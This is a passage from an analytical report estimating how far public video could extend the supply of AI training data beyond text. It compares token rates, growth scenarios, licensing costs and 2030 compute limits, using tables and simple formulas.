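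Totals for multimodal models are harder to compare because they mix text with visual data. Epoch AI lists 30 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model on 16 trillion tokens, then on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and visual data (*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, 2026). *LongCat-Next* used over 2 trillion tokens of text, images and audio.

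BAAI has published enough about *Emu3.5* to work out how much video it used. The model trained on about 13 trillion tokens, of which about 3 trillion were plain text. Its 63 million videos average 6.5 minutes, which makes 6.8 million hours, or 25 billion seconds. BAAI kept 0.27 frames a second and allowed up to 1,024 tokens for each in the first stage of training:

0.27 × 1,024 ≈ 276 tokens per second of footage

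That is close to the top of Epoch AI's range of 2 to 290. At this rate, the whole collection comes to 6.8 trillion tokens. The first stage included about 5.7 trillion tokens of frames and transcripts, so the model was probably trained on most of the footage once.

| Model | Training tokens | Video | Share of all public video |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4*, larger version | 33 trillion, text | None | – |
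| *Emu3.5* | 13 trillion, mixed | 6.8 million hours | 0.06–0.16% |
| NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5 | Not published | 1.2 million hours, from 35 million collected | 0.01–0.03% used, 0.3–0.8% collected |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni | Not published | Over 100 million hours, including audio | 0.9–2.4%, if all of it was video |

Published datasets already contain a large fraction of the usable text, but at most a few percent of the raw video. Google may have used far more video than that.

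### From a bigger stock to extra years

Suppose the largest datasets now hold D tokens and multiply by g every year. They will reach a stock of S tokens after:

years = ln(S ÷ D) ÷ ln(g)

Making the stock k times larger adds ln(k) to the top of the fraction, so the extra time is:

extra years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

The number of extra years depends on how many times larger the stock of data becomes and how fast datasets grow, not on how large datasets are today. Villalobos and colleagues found that datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year up to 2024. At that rate, doubling the stock adds 0.8 years, tripling it adds 1.3, and a tenfold increase adds 2.6. Even a thousand times as much data would add only 7.9 years.

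Under compute-optimal training, this threefold increase in data would support nine times the compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a ninefold increase would take about 1.4 years.

### Has dataset growth slowed?

Published text datasets have barely grown since April 2025. In the year before that, the largest grew 2.4 times, from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to Qwen3's 36 trillion. LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek-V4 came out more than a year after Qwen3 but used slightly smaller datasets. From April 2024 to June 2026, growth averaged about 1.5 times a year. DeepSeek's datasets grew a little faster, from 15 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 33 trillion for DeepSeek-V4, or about 1.7 times a year.

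Epoch AI's 2025 report suggested that growth in human-made data could slow as developers spent more compute on reasoning training, which needs little such data. Slower growth would also fit the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If compute for the largest training runs grew only that fast, their datasets would grow 1.6 times a year under the square-root rule, compared with 2.2 times if compute grew five times a year.

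However, one entry in Epoch AI's record lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The record lists only 23 trillion for a smaller version released the same day, although the two versions would normally share a dataset. Multiplying 150 trillion by six and by the larger model's 5.1 billion active parameters gives 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. This is close to the compute listed in the same entry, so the token count may have been calculated from compute. In that case, it would include repeated text and practice problems, and would be a poor measure of the dataset's size.

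Almost all the evidence for a slowdown comes from companies that publish their figures, and the leading American developers mostly don't. So both rates are worth considering, along with the rate of 3.7 times a year that Epoch AI fitted to its whole record.

| Stock multiplied by | Extra years at 1.5 times a year | At 2.4 times | At 3.7 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
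| 10 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 17.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |

The growth rate also affects when text would run out. If datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 36 trillion tokens in mid-2026, they would reach the effective stock of 300 trillion in late 2028, close to the forecasters' median of 2028. At a factor of 1.5 a year, they would reach it in 2031.

### Three cases for public video

The table gives values of the five factors for video and adds a sixth, the exchange rate r between visual and text tokens. The first calculation sets r to 1, as published totals implicitly do, and assumes that developers may use all the data, as the forecast for text did.

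| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds of public video | 15 trillion | 20 trillion | 40 trillion | Samples of YouTube and TikTok, plus guesses for other platforms |
| Text tokens per second | 3 | 22 | 290 | Speech; Epoch AI's central value; top of its range |
| Share kept | 3% | 10% | 50% | Published filtering pipelines |
| Share permitted | 100% | 100% | 100% | Assumption |
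| Useful repetitions | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | Experiments on repeated visual data |
| Exchange rate, r | 1 | 1 | 1 | Assumption |
| **Effective stock, in text tokens** | 2.7 trillion | 132 trillion | 20,300 trillion | |
| **Extra time at 2.4 times a year** | 4 days | 5 months | 4.8 years | |
| **Extra time at 1.5 times a year** | 8 days | 11 months | 10.4 years | |

The middle estimate of seconds of video is closer to the low estimate than the high one because people delete or hide so many TikTok posts. In the middle case, adding video to the 300 trillion effective tokens of text makes the stock 1.44 times as large. Images on the open web and the words spoken in podcasts would add only a few trillion more tokens.

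The high case is unlikely because it requires every input to be at its most favourable at once. Its total is about the same as the top of Epoch AI's range for all data in 2030, but Epoch AI assumed fewer tokens per second and more repetition. The low case is also extreme, though less so for a developer who wants only the words people speak.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their middle values shows where better measurements would help. The times below assume growth of 2.4 times a year. At 1.5 times a year, they would all be a little over twice as long.

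| Input changed | Range | Effective stock of video | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tokens per second | 3 to 290 | 18–1,740 trillion | 0.8–26 months |
| Share kept | 3% to 50% | 40–660 trillion | 1.7–16 months |
| Seconds of public video | 15 trillion to 40 trillion | 99–264 trillion | 4–9 months |
| Useful repetitions | 2 to 3.5 | 88–154 trillion | 3.5–6 months |
| Share permitted | 0.1% to 100% | 0.1–132 trillion | 0–5 months |
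| Exchange rate, r | 0 to 1 | 0–132 trillion | 0–5 months |

The number of videos is one of the less important uncertainties. A perfect count of the videos on Instagram, Facebook and the Chinese platforms could change the estimate by about five months, while the token rate could change it by more than two years. How strictly a developer filters the videos also matters more than how many there are. Permission and the exchange rate can't raise the middle case, but either can reduce it to almost nothing.

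The range for the token rate is partly an artefact, because r falls when a tokenizer makes more tokens from the same footage. The product of the token rate and r determines how many years of growth the extra data would allow, and only training experiments can measure that product.

### A platform owner and a lab that buys licences

Google could use at most the 8.8 trillion seconds of video on YouTube. A lab with $3 billion for licences could buy 12.5 million hours at $4 a minute, 25 million at $2 or 50 million at $1. The calculation assumes the lab keeps everything it buys. The other inputs are the same as in the three cases above, and both developers start with the same text.

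| Developer | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, effective stock of video | 1.6 trillion | 58 trillion | 4,500 trillion |
| Google, extra time | 2 days | 2.4 months | 3.2 years |
| Lab buying licences, effective stock of video | 0.3 trillion | 6 trillion | 180 trillion |
| Lab buying licences, extra time | Under a day | 8 days | 6.5 months |

Google's advantage in the middle case is about two months, which is surprisingly little for exclusive access to the largest collection of long videos. A lab would pay as much for its eight days as for the computing in a large training run. Neither company would have a strong reason to want video just to postpone the shortage of text.

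### If video teaches almost nothing about language

The experiments that hold text fixed suggest an exchange rate (r) near zero for general language ability. Even at r = 0.1, which one set of results makes unlikely, all public video would extend the text runway by only 18 days in the middle case. At r = 0.01, it would add two days. Spatial reasoning could be an exception. A rough estimate from captioned images put r above 3 for that skill, and if that held for video, all public video would add almost a year in the middle case.

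The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* is more optimistic, reporting that training on text and images together improved performance on both. But it compares different ways of dividing a fixed number of tokens between text and vision over the course of training. That comparison can help developers decide when to introduce images, but it can't show whether images can replace text they don't have.

For visual ability, the relevant comparison is with the video that models use now, so the outlook is quite different. In the middle case, 2 trillion seconds of video are worth keeping, and repeating them in training makes them equivalent to 6 trillion. That is 244 times the footage used to train Emu3.5, enough for 6.3 years if the amount used grows by a factor of 2.4 a year. It is only about 17 times the 100 million hours used to train Qwen3.5-Omni, enough for 3.2 years at the same rate. If the amount grew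 by a factor of 1.5 a year, the range would be about 7 to 14 years.

No one has published a reliable growth rate for video datasets, so using the rate for text is a guess. NVIDIA's video collection grew from 20 million to 35 million hours between two projects in 2025, which suggests that datasets could realistically at least double each year. Tong and colleagues found that the optimal amount of image data grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.63. If that holds for video and compute grows fivefold a year, video datasets would grow 2.8 times a year, and the time before the data runs out would shorten to about three to five years.

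Licences also look much better value for this purpose. With repetition, the 25 million hours that a lab could buy at $2 a minute would be equivalent to 11 times Emu3.5's footage. That would allow 2.7 years of growth, compared with eight days when the same purchase is used in place of text.

### Would computing power run out first?

Training on all the usable video is expensive but feasible. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 104 billion active parameters, which takes about 6.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token to train by the usual formula. The table gives the cost of training a model of that size on one pass through the 2 trillion seconds of video in the middle case. The price is based on an H100 chip that costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its full speed of 10^15 operations a second.

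| Tokens per second | Tokens in one pass | Compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22, Epoch AI's central value | 44 trillion | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | $40 million |
| 276, *Emu3.5* | 550 trillion | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP | $480 million |
| 880, Cosmos 3 when understanding video | 1,760 trillion | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP | $1.5 billion |
| 5,280, Cosmos 3 when generating video | 10,600 trillion | 6.6 × 10^27 FLOP | $9 billion |

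The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One pass over the footage at Emu3.5's rate would take about two thirds of that. Getting three times the value from the footage would take at least five passes, according to the formula of Khandelwal and colleagues, and therefore at least five times the compute. A video generator that processes every frame would need 13 times Grok 4's compute for a single pass, so its developer is more likely to run short of chips than of footage.

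The calculation is less favorable for a developer who makes the model larger as the dataset grows. The next table uses the rule of 20 tokens per parameter to convert Epoch AI's estimated compute limits for 2030 into the amount of data they would support.

| Limit on a training run in 2030 | Compute | Tokens it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site, 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP | 180–1,000 trillion |
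| Power across several US sites, 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP | 260–2,600 trillion |
| Supply of chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP | 580–4,100 trillion |
| Delays as signals pass through the model | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP | 3,200–18,000 trillion |

Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the first constraint. Such a run would use about 820 trillion tokens. In the middle case, text and video together come to 432 trillion tokens, so data would run out before compute. In the high case, the combined stock is far more than any of these limits would support, so compute would run out first. Data and compute would run out together if each second of video were worth about 86 text tokens, which is about four times Epoch AI's central value but well within its range. Epoch AI later projected 10^29 FLOP for 2030, which would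 support 580 trillion tokens and lower that figure to about 46 tokens per second of video.

Recent models train on much more data for their compute than this rule implies. LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek-V4 both have about 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 48 or 49 billion are active for each token. They trained on around 700 tokens per active parameter, or about 20 per parameter counting inactive ones. At 700 tokens per active parameter, a run of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about three times Grok 4's compute, would use all the text and video in the middle case. Some of the largest runs probably need less data than this, because they have larger active models or use much of their compute for reinforcement learning, which takes little new data. But a developer who kept to this ratio at that scale would run short of data years before power or chips became the limit.
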